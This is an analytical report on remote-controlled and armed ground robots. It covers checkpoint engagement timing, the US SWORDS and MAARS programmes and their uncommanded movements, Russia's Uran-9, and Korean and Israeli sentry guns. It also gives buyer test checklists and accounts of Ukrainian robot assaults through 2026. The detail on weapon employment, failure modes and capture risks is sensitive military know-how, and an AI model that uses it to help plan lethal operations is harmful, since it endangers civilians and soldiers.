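For those 4.9 seconds, an innocent driver and a bomber look the same. Once the innocent driver brakes, a gunner at the barrier has 2.3 seconds to notice and hold fire. A second warning would come too late. The next table shows how the gunner's margin changes with the car's speed and the distance at which the operator first sees it.

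| Car's speed | Seen at 100 m | Seen at 200 m | Seen at 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7.1 s | 19.1 s | 31.1 s |
| 50 km/h | 2.3 s | 9.5 s | 16.7 s |
| 80 km/h | none | 4.1 s | 8.6 s |

In the US account of the Calipari shooting, the car was travelling at 80 km/h from 140 metres away, which would have left a margin of about 1.4 seconds. At the Italian driver's lowest estimate of his speed, the margin would have been more than seven seconds. These figures are illustrations based on round numbers, and rain or a tired driver would shorten the margins.

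The 0.4-second link delay matters little here, because seeing and warning a car 100 metres earlier gains 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h. A robot parked beside the road also doesn't need steering. Losing the link altogether is more serious, so the road still needs signs and a barrier that work without the link.

### When no soldier stands in the blast

Soldiers at the barrier can't safely use the whole margin, because a large car bomb could kill everyone there from 32 metres away. A gunner who suspects a bomb therefore has a strong reason to fire before the driver has had time to brake. If the soldiers are a few hundred metres back and only a robot stands at the barrier, the operator can let the car arrive, because a bomb would destroy the robot instead of them. A confused driver can then stop or hit some concrete without being shot.

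The cost of waiting could be modest. Suppose six of the 600 incidents in early 2006 had involved real car bombs, and each had destroyed a TALON. At Miller's 2009 price, replacing the six robots would have cost about $930,000. Soldiers killed more than 30 civilians in the 600 incidents. How many of them a robot could have saved depends on how many were at checkpoints, and the published figures don't include that number.

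Waiting helps only if the blast would hit nobody else. Other drivers may be queuing at the barrier, and people may live beside the road. A bomber may also drive straight past an empty post towards whatever the post was protecting. The layout therefore matters as much as the robot. The operator needs an outer barrier where a car can stop away from other people, and a second, stronger barrier farther in.

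Distance should also reduce fear. An Iraqi quoted by RFE/RL said that checkpoint soldiers expected an explosion at any moment and kept their fingers on the trigger. Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous* presents Thomas Gregory's research on how soldiers used the idea of "hostile intent" to justify lethal force. An operator out of danger has less reason to see hostile intent in bad driving. But a remote operator knows less about the street and may find it easier to shoot at a figure on a screen. No published trial has compared remote operators with on-site guards on the same road.

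A commander who buys a robot but doesn't change the orders on when to fire may gain very little. If the operator is allowed to fire on any car that passes the warning line, people will die at the same point on the road as before, but to protect a machine instead of soldiers. The law on firing at cars is a separate matter, but the commander can order the operator to wait.

### How civilians respond to a robot guard

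All this assumes that drivers will understand and obey a robot. The most relevant experiments used pedestrians in a virtual market. *Robot Peacekeepers* (Bliss, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports three years of US Air Force-funded research on how people respond to armed robots that give them orders.

Participants had to buy items from 18 stalls in a set order. As they shopped, robots with non-lethal weapons approached and demanded that they hand over personal belongings. The researchers recorded whether people complied, how long they took to decide and how much they trusted the robot. In the first year, 153 people from the United States, China, Japan and Israel took part, and the robots worded their demands in different ways. In the second and third years, 140 people from the United States, China and Japan took part. The researchers first varied the robot's patrol orders and whether it had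 a lethal weapon in reserve, then varied its appearance and whether it carried a taser or pepper spray.

American and Chinese participants generally complied most often. People tended to take longer to decide when the robot was on the offensive, when it had a lethal weapon in reserve and when it looked like a machine. They trusted humanlike robots more. They also took longer to decide about robots with pepper spray but trusted them more, so slower decisions didn't always mean less trust.

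The extra hesitation could be dangerous at a checkpoint. One more second would make the driver in the time budget hit the barrier, and a gunner might mistake the delay for defiance. *Robot Peacekeepers* doesn't report how many seconds the weapon added, and its findings may not apply to drivers trying to brake, because it studied shoppers deciding whether to give up a possession.

The sample was also limited to people recruited through college classes, language schools and government laboratories, none of whom was living under a foreign army. Some sessions took place in cafés and churches. The study had no human guard for comparison, so it can't show whether people obey a robot more or less readily than a soldier. The team had begun repeating the third-year experiment with a virtual-reality headset to make it feel more real.

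Other research, described in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, suggests that most people don't trust a robot to tell them what to do, and that it matters whether the robot is presented as the authority. A live human voice from the loudspeaker may therefore work better than a synthetic one. An army could test this cheaply on a closed road, with local drivers and an unarmed robot, by measuring how far each car travels after the first signal.

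### Fixed guns on borders and at crossings

Some armies have used remote-controlled guns fixed in place instead of mobile robots. When Samsung announced the SGR-A1 for the demilitarised zone between South and North Korea, The Register (2007) pointed out that a fixed post avoids many of the problems mobile robots have with power, communications and rough ground. South Korea expected to have fewer conscripts, and the machine could take over hours of watching from them.

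The SGR-A1 carries a machine gun and has heat and motion detectors that alert a command centre. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, it treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy, then challenges them by voice to give an access code. Treating everyone as an enemy would be disastrous at a checkpoint, where nearly everyone who approaches is a civilian with a reason to pass. Even in the zone, it could endanger someone defecting from the North.

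Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 can fire without human approval. Early reports said that an operator had to approve firing, but *Killer Robots Factsheet* (2020), published by Korea Peace Now, which campaigns against such weapons, says that various sources confirmed it could also act on its own. Velez-Green, an analyst who thinks such weapons can sometimes make war less likely, also describes it as able to identify and destroy targets autonomously. Both accounts describe what the machine can do, but neither establishes that South Korean troops have ever let it fire without a person's command. An overseer would need to see the army's settings and orders to find out.

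Israel's remote-controlled guns have a longer record of use. Its Sentry Tech system put machine guns in armoured towers along the Gaza fence, and soldiers in distant control rooms aim them through cameras and fire them. According to public accounts, a person decides whether to shoot. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used drones to knock out some of these guns along with communications towers, and fighters then crossed the fence. Keeping few soldiers at the fence exposed fewer of them to ordinary attacks, but it also left fewer to defend it when the guns and communications links failed together.

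The system in Hebron is closer to a checkpoint robot, because Palestinians walk past it every day. In September 2022 the newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had mounted a remote-controlled launcher made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street. It could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it was testing the system for crowd control, without live ammunition. A person selects the target, and Smart Shooter's software can then lock on and track it. Sponge-tipped bullets can cause serious injuries, so residents and overseers need to know who may order a shot, what warning comes first and whether the army keeps the video.

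## Arming a bomb-disposal robot: SWORDS and its successors

The US Army meant SWORDS, the armed version of the TALON, to drive to wherever soldiers needed a gun, unlike the remote-controlled guns in Hebron and along the Gaza fence, which stay where soldiers install them. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, but they ended up behind sandbags, and no public account records any of them firing at an enemy.

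### From a soldiers' request to three robots

The idea came from soldiers who already used the TALON against bombs. In the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, Bob Quinn of Foster-Miller, the TALON's maker, says they loved the disposal robot, "but let's put some weapons on it". Foster-Miller and Picatinny Arsenal, the Army's weapons research centre in New Jersey, spent about six months and $2 million arming it. They saved time by using cameras, night vision and zoom lenses that the Army already had. The armed robot carried one of two standard machine guns with 300 to 350 rounds, cost about $200,000 and had a top speed of about 6 km/h. Foster-Miller's sales sheet *TALON Robots* said the Army had tested it for armed reconnaissance and would soon be able to field it.

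In January 2005 the Army was planning to send 18 SWORDS robots to Iraq that March or April, but none went. Lemonodor's *SWORDS* (2007), a blog post that reproduces a Wired report, attributes this to safety concerns. The robots occasionally spun out of control, which was a nuisance during bomb disposal but would be far more serious on a robot carrying a loaded machine gun. Engineers reworked the robot, and it passed an Army safety review in 2006.

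The three robots reached Iraq in April 2007, according to National Defense's *Rifle toting robots go into battles in Iraq*, or in June, according to *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a US Army officer's paper for the Naval War College. By then the Army had approved the purchase of 80 more, and the programme manager, Michael Zecca, said soldiers wanted 20 of them immediately.

The money for the 80 robots never came, which an Army spokesman quoted in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) blamed on limited funding in fiscal 2006 and 2007. At the 2005 price, they would have cost about $16 million. The military was buying bomb-disposal TALONs by the thousand at around $100,000 each, so it could probably have found the money if its leaders had trusted the armed version.

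### From the camera picture to the shot

A person made every decision to fire SWORDS. In outline, the process worked like this:

1. The robot's cameras sent pictures to a control unit up to about 800 metres away.
2. The operator looked for a target on the screen and decided whether to shoot.
3. The operator activated the gun mount, which accepted only encrypted commands and first required an authentication code, according to the online magazine Strange Horizons.
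4. The operator pressed a button, and the control unit sent the command to the robot.
5. The robot checked that the command had arrived promptly, then fired the gun electrically.

Before the robots went to Iraq, engineers added the check described in the last step. In earlier versions, a weak signal could delay a command by as much as eight seconds. At top speed the robot would travel about 14 metres in that time, and a person could walk in front of the gun between the operator's decision and the shot. After the change, the robot ignored any command that arrived late. The engineers also added what Zecca called a kill switch, which shut the robot down completely.

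A robot that ignores late commands won't fire a late shot, but it could also ignore a late order to cease fire. The lighter of the two machine guns fires 750 rounds a minute, so if the robot rejected that order, the gun could fire 100 rounds in eight seconds. A safer design lets the gun fire only while it keeps receiving a fresh signal. A buyer has to ask which design the seller uses, because "the robot rejects delayed commands" could describe either.

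The makers also promised better shooting. Quinn told the Los Angeles Times that a soldier who could hit a basketball at 300 metres could hit a nickel with SWORDS. A steady mount removes the effects of a soldier's breathing and flinching, but at 300 metres even a bolted-down light machine gun scatters its bullets more widely than the width of a nickel, about 2 cm. Strange Horizons reports that in tests the robot could hit targets up to two kilometres away but was "not as accurate" when there was movement, a serious limitation for a mobile robot.

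The operator also has to recognise the target, but Shay points out that the robot's cameras showed less detail than the human eye and covered a narrower area. In a town, where concrete and steel weaken the radio signal, the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot. The operator might therefore be in danger, and would have to watch the street as well as the screen.

The usual reply is that a robot can wait before shooting, as it can at a checkpoint. Joe Dyer of iRobot said that "a robot can shoot second". Waiting helps if it gives the operator a better view or the other person time to surrender. It helps much less if the picture is so poor that the operator still can't tell after ten seconds whether somebody is holding a rifle or a broom.

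Shay also doubted that the robot was needed. It was noisier than a soldier, and it took one soldier to operate, who was already close to the target. Armed drones, by contrast, could reach places where the United States had no troops. Shay thought that sending an armed robot into people's homes would lead Iraqis and Afghans to think that American soldiers were unwilling to take risks on their behalf.

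### Why they stayed behind sandbags

Quinn said in 2008 that senior Army leaders were not comfortable sending the robots on combat missions (Magnuson, *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*). Soldiers placed them in fixed positions instead. Quinn complained that an army might as well put a mobile weapon "on a tripod" if it wouldn't let the weapon move.

Magnuson, writing almost a decade later in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, says that the commander in Iraq wanted the robots used as remote-controlled gun positions, and that the sandbags weighed the chassis down. Soldiers can stay out of the gun's line of fire if the chassis can't turn, because they know which directions the gun can cover. No position near the robot is reliably safe if the chassis can drive or slide by itself.

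The robots did some work from these positions. Shay quotes Duane Gotvald, deputy project manager of the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, as saying that the 3rd Infantry Division had used them for surveillance and guard duty. Gotvald said that the robots had not used their guns in combat, that "some technical issues still remain" and that the programme had no funding.

Colonel England, who wrote requirements for infantry robots, opposed the deployment because he doubted the robot's mechanical reliability and thought the training ineffective. He told AFCEA, which also describes the gun mount as top-heavy, that "nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot." Quinn blamed the lack of tactics on the small number of robots. The Army would not buy more without proven tactics, and soldiers could not develop tactics with only three.

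Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme executive officer for ground combat systems, gave an earlier cause. The Army had developed SWORDS to meet an urgent request and had skipped much of the usual engineering. Buying the bomb-disposal TALON in a hurry had worked fairly well, partly because a fault usually meant only a lost robot or a delay. The same haste was harder to justify for an armed robot, because a fault could make it shoot somebody.

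### The gun that moved without a command

In April 2008, someone at a robotics conference asked Fahey what had happened to SWORDS. According to Popular Mechanics, he said that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", but that the robots had never fired when they weren't supposed to. The magazine interpreted this to mean that the robot had swung in the wrong direction and that the Army had quickly withdrawn it.

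Two days later, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robots had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers. Magnuson, who was at the same conference, also heard Fahey describe the movement. Neither reporter wrote that Fahey said the gun pointed at anybody or that the movement happened in Iraq.

Fahey and Foster-Miller soon corrected the story. In Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008), Fahey wrote that SWORDS was "still deployed". Cynthia Black, a spokeswoman for Foster-Miller, called the whole thing an urban legend but acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the 2006 safety certification:

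- A loose wire caused one, after which the company gave every circuit redundant wiring.
- A broken solder joint caused another, and the company began double-soldering its connections.
- In the third case, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. Its motor began to overheat, the robot shut the motor off, and it slid downhill.

The third fault shows how a protective feature can create a new danger. Shutting off an overheating motor is sensible on level ground, but on a slope it lets a heavy, armed robot roll downhill unless the robot has a brake that holds without power.

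In its denial, Foster-Miller also claimed that the military had never planned to buy more than three robots, Strange Horizons reports. That contradicts the plan to send 18 and the Army's approval of 80 more. The "technical issues" in Gotvald's statement also remained unexplained, as Popular Mechanics complained in a follow-up quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*.

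Magnuson later wrote that a SWORDS chassis moved without a command during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment, but it is unclear when this happened. If it was in 2007, it contradicts the company's claim that all such movements came before the certification. But the Army had been about to deploy the robots in early 2005 as well, so the movement may have been one of the three cases Black described.

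SWORDS robots moved without commands during development in the United States, and Fahey confirmed that a turret had done so. He and Foster-Miller agreed that no gun had fired by itself. The claim that a robot aimed at American troops in Iraq has no known first-hand source, so it is not a reliable precedent. The faults in testing were still serious. Fahey said that "everybody lost confidence" in the robot, and warned that a bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years.

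### Explosives on a MARCbot

While the Army spent years making SWORDS safe enough to deploy, one unit in Iraq reportedly taped Claymore anti-personnel mines to its MARCbots, the small camera robots that patrols used to inspect suspicious objects (Singer, *Robots at War*, 2009). If the soldiers thought an insurgent was hiding in an alley, they sent a MARCbot in first. If it found somebody waiting in ambush, they set off the mine, which also destroyed the robot. Singer calls the MARCbot the first ground robot to draw blood in Iraq.

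The evidence for this is thin. Singer said he heard about it from an American soldier while researching a book, according to the Associated Press (2016). Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter* describes one incident, in which troops were "working up a solution on the fly", while the other two accounts suggest it happened more than once. Singer's published account gives no unit, date or number of dead. The story is believable because the MARCbot was cheap and soldiers already sacrificed robots, but it doesn't show how common the practice was.

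In a well-documented case in July 2016, police in Dallas also armed a bomb-disposal robot. A gunman had killed five officers. After negotiations failed, the police put an explosive device on the robot's arm, drove the robot to him and killed him. The police chief said the alternatives would have put officers in grave danger.

Both cases are difficult for anyone writing rules. Shay defines an armed robot as one with a part designed to kill, and deliberately excludes disposal robots that could kill but were not designed to. Under that definition, neither the MARCbot nor the Dallas robot was armed when its owners bought it. A robot that can place a charge beside a bomb can also place one beside a person, so an overseer needs rules on what crews may attach to any robot, as well as rules on robots sold with guns.

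### MAARS

Foster-Miller had already begun building a larger successor, the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System (MAARS). Its brochure advertised better control, awareness of the surroundings, mobility, firepower and safety than SWORDS offered. MAARS carried a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers, and crews could replace the weapons with an arm that lifted about 54 kg. The company also gave it non-lethal rounds, a siren and a loudspeaker so an operator could warn people before shooting.

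In August 2008 the company demonstrated MAARS to military police at Fort Polk in Louisiana. The Army News Service (2008) describes one scenario at a traffic control point with a suspected suicide bomber. In another, a TALON blew open a steel-reinforced door, and MAARS entered the building to look for a hostage. When the exercise's enemy opened fire, MAARS used its machine gun. The battalion's commander said a $300,000 robot would be worth its price if it saved one soldier.

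The company chose the robots and demonstrated them in planned scenes. The demonstration could show that an operator was able to steer, talk and shoot through the machine, but not how often the operator would mistake a hostage for a gunman or what would happen if the robot lost its link just inside the door.

MAARS also had a sensor that located the source of gunfire so that the robot could shoot back. The sensor could help an operator find an attacker quickly, but in a street with several people shooting, it might point towards a friendly soldier, so the operator still had to look before firing.

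Strange Horizons says the first MAARS went to Iraq for field testing in June 2008, with much less publicity than SWORDS. By about that time, according to AFCEA's *Robots Up in Arms*, three Army units were preparing to go to war with robots that had only non-lethal weapons, and the Army was considering an armed version for small units, possibly by 2013.

MAARS performed again at Fort Benning in 2010, this time with money from the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, and Magnuson says it did what it was supposed to. But almost a decade after SWORDS reached Iraq, neither the Army nor the Marine Corps had an established programme to buy armed ground robots. The Army never built the 80 extra SWORDS.

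SWORDS was one of many robotic systems that didn't last. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (2016), from the Center for the Study of the Drone, followed up 30 systems of all kinds that Singer had presented in 2009 as the start of a revolution. It found 13 in use, three still in development, and 14, including SWORDS, cancelled or no longer used.

### Russia's Uran-9 in Syria

Russia tried a much bigger machine. The Uran-9 is a tracked robot of about ten tonnes with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, and its crew controls it from a separate vehicle. Russia acknowledged in 2018 that it had tested the robot in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, of the Russian Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, then described the results at a conference in St Petersburg, and they were poor:

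- The crew lost control of the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- Among buildings, the control link reached only 300 to 500 metres, although the maker advertised about three kilometres.
- The cannon sometimes fired late, and failed completely on one occasion.
- The robot could not shoot accurately while moving, and its sensors could spot targets only to about two kilometres.
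- Parts of the tracks and suspension wore out or broke too easily.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 19 losses of control without knowing how many hours the robot operated. The two long losses matter most to a commander, because a crew could wait out a one-minute loss, but an hour and a half is far too long to leave a loaded cannon unattended.

The late shots are at least as worrying as the lost link. If a crew fires and nothing happens, they may assume the gun has jammed and send somebody towards it, or they may turn the turret to check. Either could be fatal if the gun then goes off.

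Anisimov did not expect robots like this to manage ordinary combined combat for another 10 to 15 years, though he saw a use for them in attacks on fortified positions. The maker said it had fixed the faults found in Syria, and Russia accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019. No comparable results have shown how well the fixes work. In Ukraine, both armies have come to rely on smaller and cheaper robots.

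### The US Robotic Combat Vehicle

The US Army returned to the idea with the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which it planned in light, medium and heavy versions. This time it had soldiers try substitute vehicles before it chose a design. In 2020 a platoon at Fort Carson in Colorado used modified Bradley fighting vehicles to control robots built from old armoured personnel carriers. A larger experiment at Fort Hood in Texas in 2022 used purpose-built prototypes, some from QinetiQ. Breaking Defense shows another substitute during a live-fire exercise in 2021.

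These experiments addressed England's main complaint about SWORDS, that nobody knew how to use it. Before the Army bought a fleet, soldiers could find out how many people a robot needed and how far ahead it could scout. The Army later concentrated on the light version and paid four companies to develop competing designs.

The Army cancelled the programme in 2025 as part of a wider cut in vehicle purchases. Its leaders still liked the idea of a robot that goes ahead of the troops, but they said this one had become too expensive to lose to cheap drones. The case for an expendable robot depends on its price. A commander might accept losing several SWORDS robots, at $200,000 each, to protect one soldier. A vehicle costing millions needs armour, escorts and recovery teams, so soldiers have to take risks to protect it.

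Nearly twenty years after SWORDS, the Army had again cancelled a prominent armed ground robot program before using the robots in battle, though the cancellation doesn't mean that the soldiers found them useless.

### Rifles on four legs

The newest machines walk on four legs. In October 2021 the American company Ghost Robotics exhibited one with a rifle on its back. US Marine special-operations troops later evaluated robots of this type with a remote-controlled gun. The gun's maker said that a person had to decide to fire. In 2024 the US Army tested a four-legged robot armed with a rifle against small drones in Saudi Arabia.

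China presented its own version in May 2024, during an exercise with Cambodia. State television showed a four-legged robot carrying an automatic rifle, and a soldier said it could scout and attack in towns in place of people. China also displayed four-legged military robots at its parade in Beijing in September 2025. These displays do not show that troops would trust the robots beside them in combat.

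Legs help on stairs and rubble, where the robot might otherwise get stuck. But much of the accuracy claimed for SWORDS came from its steady mount, and a light four-legged robot has to absorb the gun's recoil without shifting its aim. It can also fall over and leave the gun pointing in a new direction. Neither country has published how often its robots hit the target, fell or lost their link during these trials, so a buyer can learn little from the videos.

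Engineers at Picatinny Arsenal list much the same problems for any gun on a ground robot as SWORDS had. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots* names safety, effectiveness, reliability and how much human involvement military doctrine requires.

### What to ask before buying an armed robot

A buyer can use the faults in these programmes to decide what to ask a seller and which tests to watch. All the tests below should begin with the weapon unloaded, and the buyer's own soldiers should operate the robot.

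| Possible failure | What to ask | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The robot or gun moves without a command | When has this happened, what caused it, and what changed afterwards? | Long runs in heat and on slopes, with parts deliberately disconnected |
| The link drops or delays a command | Does the gun stop when the signal stops, and does it reject late commands? | Cut and weaken the link while the robot is driving and while it is firing |
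| A friend enters the line of fire | What limits the gun's direction if the chassis turns, slides or falls over? | Move dummies around the robot while the operator sees only its cameras |
| The enemy captures the robot | Could somebody remove and fire the gun, or use a captured control unit? | Have soldiers play the enemy and try to take it away |
| The gun jams, fires late or misses | What are the results on the move, and how does the crew clear a jam safely? | Fire on a range after a long drive over rough ground |

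A seller's claim of "no faults in testing" for uncommanded movement means little without the number of hours tested. If faults occur at random at a steady rate, and a robot runs for N hours without one, a buyer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N per hour. After 300 faultless hours, the buyer can be 95% confident only that the robot averages less than one fault per 100 hours. Three robots on guard around the clock would together run for 100 hours in less than a day and a half.

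The army would need about 6,500 hours of running without a fault, or three months of continuous running by all three robots, to be equally confident that together they would make less than one uncommanded movement a month. If engineers change the wiring or software that controls movement, some of that testing has to start again.

A limit on the turret's swing protects friendly troops only while the chassis stays still. If the turret can't turn more than 60 degrees to either side but the robot itself turns around, the gun can still point at soldiers who were behind it. The buyer should ask whether the limits are set by compass bearing or relative to the robot's body, and what happens to them if the robot loses track of its heading.

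Capture was an early worry with SWORDS. Anthony Sebasto, a technology manager at Picatinny, wouldn't tell the Los Angeles Times what would happen if the robot and its controller fell into enemy hands. Critics quoted in *Gun toting robots* asked what would stop insurgents from loading it onto a truck and driving off. Encryption may prevent them from controlling the robot remotely, but they could still unbolt its standard machine gun and use it by hand. A self-destruct charge could destroy the gun, but it could also kill a child who finds the robot or the soldiers who come to recover it. A commander who can't keep troops close enough to guard the robot if it is disabled should hesitate to send it out armed.

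## Armed reconnaissance and holding ground in Ukraine

The US Army kept its SWORDS robots behind sandbags, but since 2024 Ukrainian units have been driving armed robots up to Russian positions and opening fire. By 2026, such attacks were a regular but small part of the war.

Brigades first brought the robots to the front to carry supplies. Both sides fly many first-person-view (FPV) drones there, which are small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that these drones have effectively stopped ordinary vehicles from bringing up supplies, rotating troops or fetching the wounded. Once a brigade had robots, operators and a workshop, adding a gun was a much smaller step. CEPA describes soldiers welding mounts onto small tracked and wheeled robots and testing machine guns, rocket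 launchers and flamethrowers.

Ukrainian industry delivered about 2,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute. *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Kuzio, 2026) reported a plan to produce more than 20,000 in 2026, and CEPA later reported that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had set a goal of at least 50,000 for that year. These totals cover robots of every kind and include replacements for lost ones, so they don't show the size of the fleet. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) put the fleet at several thousand in September.

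The Ukrainian company DevDroid sells the army a robot for about $30,000, or about $50,000 with a heavy machine gun. The armed version costs about a quarter of what a SWORDS robot did in 2005, so a Ukrainian commander can afford to lose some.

### How a sortie works

A sortie usually starts with aerial drones. Their crews find a Russian position, watch who comes and goes, and often attack it before anything moves on the ground. Meanwhile, the ground robot's crew choose a route. Kuzio quotes a Ukrainian staff officer, call sign Shuhai, who warned that any pit, crater or trench can endanger a ground robot. Its crew therefore have to know the terrain much better than a drone pilot does.

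The robot then drives forward under remote control, ideally with a drone overhead to show the driver what the robot's low cameras miss. At 10 km/h, a robot that starts 8 km back needs about 48 minutes to arrive. By then, the soldiers the drone saw may have left and someone else may have arrived. The operator therefore needs to identify the target again before firing, by comparing the gun camera's view with the drone's.

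Operators can work far from their targets. Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that operators in Operation Vivaldi, its offensive near Lyman in autumn 2026, worked from shelters tens of kilometres behind the line of contact (Ukrinform, *Операції «Вівальді»*, 2026).

After firing, the robot may withdraw, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes in attacks on dugouts. It may also stay to guard the spot. Other robots carry explosives and are not meant to return. In Operation Vivaldi, the corps' strike-robot unit, NC13, used robots that combined the two types. Each fired two grenade launchers at a Russian position, then drove into the shelter and exploded.

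Crews also lose robots they wanted back. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a commander says that robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, because of FPV drones and mines. If gun robots last no longer than the others, each mission with a $50,000 robot costs roughly $12,500 to $17,000 in lost machines.

### What a ground robot adds to a drone

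Drones do most of the scouting because they are faster, can see over trees and buildings, and don't get stuck in ditches. A ground robot scouting alone is also easy to find. In autumn 2025 Russian troops moved a Kurier, a tracked robot with an automatic grenade launcher, onto flat ground close to Ukrainian positions near Pokrovsk. A patrolling Ukrainian drone crew noticed it, and FPV drones destroyed it, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025).

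When a robot attacks in Ukraine, a drone has usually already found the enemy, and the robot brings something the drone can't carry. The term "armed reconnaissance" therefore overstates how much scouting the robot does in most attacks.

Ground robots often carry weapons too heavy for an FPV drone, such as an automatic grenade launcher, which weighs more than 35 kg. The Lowy Institute reports that in November 2025 a robot with a machine gun fought a Russian armoured carrier at close range. According to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), Ukraine's 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked with three robots in May 2026, one of which distracted the defenders while another delivered 300 kg of explosives to their shelter. CEPA points out that soldiers in basements or dugouts are hard to find or kill from the air, and that clearing such places has usually meant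 sending infantry.

A ground robot can also park, switch off its motors and watch a road for hours, while a small drone needs a fresh battery after a short flight. One Ukrainian quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* said that robots need no food, water or logs for a shelter, and called the robot "a hunk of iron sent to do the job". It does need charged batteries and ammunition, which people or other machines have to bring.

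Ukrainian soldiers think the robots also frighten people. Obi, a special-operations soldier, told CEPA that a robot with a machine gun was probably more intimidating than an infantryman in many situations. Shuhai said intercepted messages from one attack showed total panic among the Russians. Both men were describing their own side's weapon, and the shock may wear off as Russian soldiers get used to the robots.

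Some armed robots mainly support drones or other robots. Crews use machine-gun robots to shoot at Russian drones that lie in wait beside supply roads, and other robots carry FPV drones closer to the enemy before launching them.

### The first attacks without infantry

In early December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with FPV drones and ground robots but no infantry. Defence Blog's *Robots replace infantry in Ukraine’s Kharkiv offensive* describes dozens of robotic systems with machine guns and says that robots also laid and cleared mines.

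Nearly all of this comes from the brigade. Defence Blog used its press release, and 112.ua's *Ukrainian Armed Forces First Attacked Occupants Exclusively with Robotic Systems* relied on its spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiarov. Dehtiarov said the attack was meant to create conditions for the brigade's units to advance, so the brigade still expected soldiers to move forward afterwards. Neither report gives the number of robots lost.

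Ukrainian forces cleared a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk in February 2026, again without soldiers on the ground, according to CEPA. On 13 April the president's office said that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position with no infantry and no losses, according to UNITED24 Media. In November, almost two years after Lyptsi, 24 Канал described another attack as the first in history to use only robots. A claim to be first is therefore of little use to a commander, who needs to know whether the robots took the position, who occupied it afterwards and for how long.

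### Forty-five days at one position

In December 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, part of the Third Army Corps, reported that a robot with a machine gun had defended an important position for 45 days while aerial drones kept watch. Kuzio identifies it as a DevDroid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, and says it could detect Russian troops moving at night and suppressed their assaults. The Modern War Institute also mentions a robot from this brigade that held a position for over a month.

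One robot is very unlikely to have stood there for 45 days, or 1,080 hours, without help. Even if it averaged only one fault per 100 hours, far better than the older robots in the American studies, the chance of it lasting that long without a fault would be about 1 in 50,000. It would also run out of power. The brigade must have recharged, reloaded and repaired it along the way, or replaced it.

This changes what a commander should learn from the claim, even if the claim is true. If the robot drives back for servicing every few days, it leaves the position empty unless a second robot takes over. If a soldier goes forward to service it, the robot reduces the danger to soldiers but doesn't remove it. None of the accounts gives the number of Russian attacks, hours the gun was ready to fire, or service visits.

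A robot with a machine gun can hold a position in the sense that it can stop people from crossing the ground it covers, which is often what a defender needs most. But it cannot search the cellar behind it or dig a new shelter after a bombardment. Oleh Fedoryshyn, DevDroid's head of research and design, told CEPA that it is easier to control an area around the clock from a safe place 50 km away. Dmytro, a soldier in the brigade that made the 45-day claim, told CEPA that the enemy will be wherever there is no Ukrainian infantry.

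### Five men north of Dobropillya

Noone describes a more limited success in 2026. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk region. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots that carried large-calibre machine guns. No Ukrainian soldiers took part on the ground. Noone writes that the Russians never heard the robots, though it is unclear how anyone could know that.

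The robots had an easier task because the Russians were few, isolated and behind Ukrainian lines, so the robots didn't have to cross a defended front. Noone also credits the Starlink connection. The attack is reasonable evidence that robots can help deal with small groups of infiltrators, a job infantry would otherwise do. It is much weaker evidence that they can help attack a prepared line. Noone doesn't explain how the operators checked that nobody else was in the buildings.

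In August 2024, commandos from five Ukrainian military intelligence units crossed the Black Sea to raid the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, as Bidochko (2026) recounts in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. In July 2026, according to Noone, the army attempted a raid there by dropping an ARK-1 robot armed with a machine gun onto the spit, but the outcome remains unclear.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

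The largest reported robot attack was an assault by 28 Ukrainian ground robots on Russian positions near Lyman. Russian Telegram channels described it in early November 2026, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Two robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. The channels attributed the attack to the Third Army Corps and said that Russian forces repelled it. 24 Канал adds that, by the Russian account, FPV drones and air-dropped munitions stopped the robots.

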